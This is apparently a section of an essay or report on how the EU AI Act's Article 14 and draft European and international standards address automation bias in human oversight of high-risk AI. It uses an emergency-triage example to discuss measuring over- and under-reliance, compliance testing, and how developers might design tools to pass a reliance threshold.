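The most important law here is the European Union's AI Act, which regulates "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, policing and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the Act's rules on human oversight. The developer must supply the system so that its overseers can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

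Article 14 sets no measure of automation bias, no threshold and no baseline for judging over-reliance. It also regulates awareness rather than behaviour, and awareness may not change behaviour. In Ren's experiment, how well students recognised ChatGPT's influence on them was separate from how much they followed it. Similarly, a nurse could pass a quiz on automation bias and still accept every reassurance from the triage tool.

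The clause on automation bias is also one-sided, because it addresses over-use but not under-use. In the triage example, the nurses' departures from the baseline cause 160 units of avoidable harm per 1,000 patients, about 105 from warnings they rejected and 55 from reassurances they accepted. A developer that only warned nurses against trusting the tool would address the 55 units and might increase the 105. Article 14 doesn't mention under-use, though its duty to help people understand the system's capacities could cover it.

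Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. An inspector can check whether this procedure was followed, but that doesn't show how often the two people confirm a false match because both have seen the same output.

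The rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and policing. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028. Emergency triage is on the Annex III list, but a triage tool may also count as a medical device, so its developer would have to check which date applies.

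Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the rules cover it only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. So a private company could keep using an old hiring tool indefinitely without Article 14 applying.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the law for focusing on developers, when automation bias also depends on the context in which people work. They question whether requiring awareness is enough and propose that the technical standards refer to the state of the research. The triage report supports their criticism of the focus on developers. The developer decides whether the tool displays a probability, but the hospital decides how many patients each nurse must see per hour, and either decision could change the result.

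### What the standards bodies are drafting

A law this general leaves the details to technical standards. Once the EU recognises a European standard for the Act, a developer that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A measure written into such a standard would therefore have far more influence than one in a journal.

The relevant draft is Part 3 of the same European framework whose first part covers logging. Germany's standards body, DIN, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). It has clauses called "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias", the second of which goes beyond the wording of Article 14. But according to the table of contents, both clauses and the start of the next fit on one page of the 29-page document. That leaves no room for a measurement procedure, although the testing clause could require developers to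 test and let them choose how, in which case they could pick the measure that makes their product look best. DIN accepted comments on the draft until 7 October 2026, so the text can still change.

*AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the British standards body BSI, states that the standard isn't specific to any sector and is mainly for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service. Such a general standard can't specify how serious it is to miss a patient, but it could require the developer to name a baseline and publish the counts.

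The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are working on a separate document, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), and took comments on a draft until February 2026. As the title indicates, it offers guidance, so it is less likely than the European standard to require measurement.

Until the European standard is ready, developers can use advice from national authorities. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, published a non-binding guide to Article 14 that suggests building a "forced error mode" into the system to test how much its users trust it. This is better than a quiz because it tests what people do. As in any test with planted errors, the developer should also count how often people reject correct output and report how large the errors were. One of AESIA's running examples is an insulin pump. A planted error must never reach a patient, so tests like these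 should be run in a simulator.

Somebody then has to judge the results. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle such requirements. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but can't find out whether nurses rely on the machine correctly by testing the product alone, because that depends on the nurses, the patients and the costs.

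The problem extends beyond Europe, because Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific requirements for human involvement in automated decisions. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on applying Article 14 and the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, and member states must take those guidelines into account when they enforce penalties. The guidelines would be a good place to set out the record and the core measures.

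### Is it too early?

Researchers don't agree on what appropriate reliance is, and a standard might adopt the wrong definition. This is a good reason not to write a pass mark into law, but records are still worth keeping, because the common rule, Schemmer and colleagues' approach and the dominance measures all start from the same eight combinations. If somebody invents a better formula in 2030, they can apply it to records from 2027. Waiting also carries a risk. Eckhardt and colleagues warn that the present confusion may lead researchers to copy unsound practices from one another, and a field can end up with a bad standard that way without anybody choosing it.

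However, Cabitza and colleagues' score for appropriate reliance also requires confidence ratings, and asking for them may change what people do, as it seems to have done in the film experiments. So every field in the record needs a justification, and confidence should probably be optional.

A common record format could work despite the objection that domains differ too much. A radiologist looks for something that is either there or not, a judge predicts what a person will do, and a tenant asks a chatbot about a lease. Core outcome sets are a precedent for allowing such differences, since each covers a single disease and nobody expects asthma and arthritis trials to measure the same things. Emergency medicine could choose its own ground truth, reference tasks and weights for different errors, and still use the same record format as everyone else. Nobody could then rank nurses against loan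 officers by how much they over-rely on advice, but that ranking would be of very little use anyway.

A more serious worry is that developers will design tools to meet the required score. Suppose a regulator decides that people must keep at least 80% of their right first answers when the tool is wrong. The triage nurses keep 69%, so the tool fails. The developer adds a tedious form that nurses must fill in before changing an answer, and they switch half as often, whether the advice is good or bad. Relative self-reliance rises to 84% and the tool passes. But the nurses miss 51 urgent patients instead of 42, and harm rises from 425 to 515 per 1,000 patients.

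Reporting the measures in pairs exposes this trick, because relative AI reliance falls from 54% to 27%. Total harm exposes it more clearly. A developer could try to influence that number too, by lobbying for favourable costs or choosing easy cases, so the hospital should set the costs, and the test should use consecutive patients or reference tasks that the developer didn't pick. Even so, developers will try to influence any number that money depends on, and only results from actual use can show whether a better score means fewer harmed patients. Until such results have shown this for a score, it is safer to require developers to publish it than to require them to reach a certain value.

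Finally, most workers see the machine's advice without recording an answer first, so a standard that requires first answers would measure a situation few of them are in. Most existing experiments on appropriate reliance have the same limitation, but a written standard could at least require a second group that sees the advice from the start, as in the triage report. The second group there missed one percentage point more of the urgent patients, but the interval runs from −5 to +7 points, so the hospital would need a larger study to rule out a difference that matters.

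A hospital could also collect first answers during ordinary work by hiding the rating for a random 5% of patients until the nurse has answered. At 200 patients a day, this would produce 1,200 records in four months. With chatbots, there is often no first answer to collect, so the standard should accept a comparison between people with and without access to the chatbot, and leave the relative reliance measures blank.
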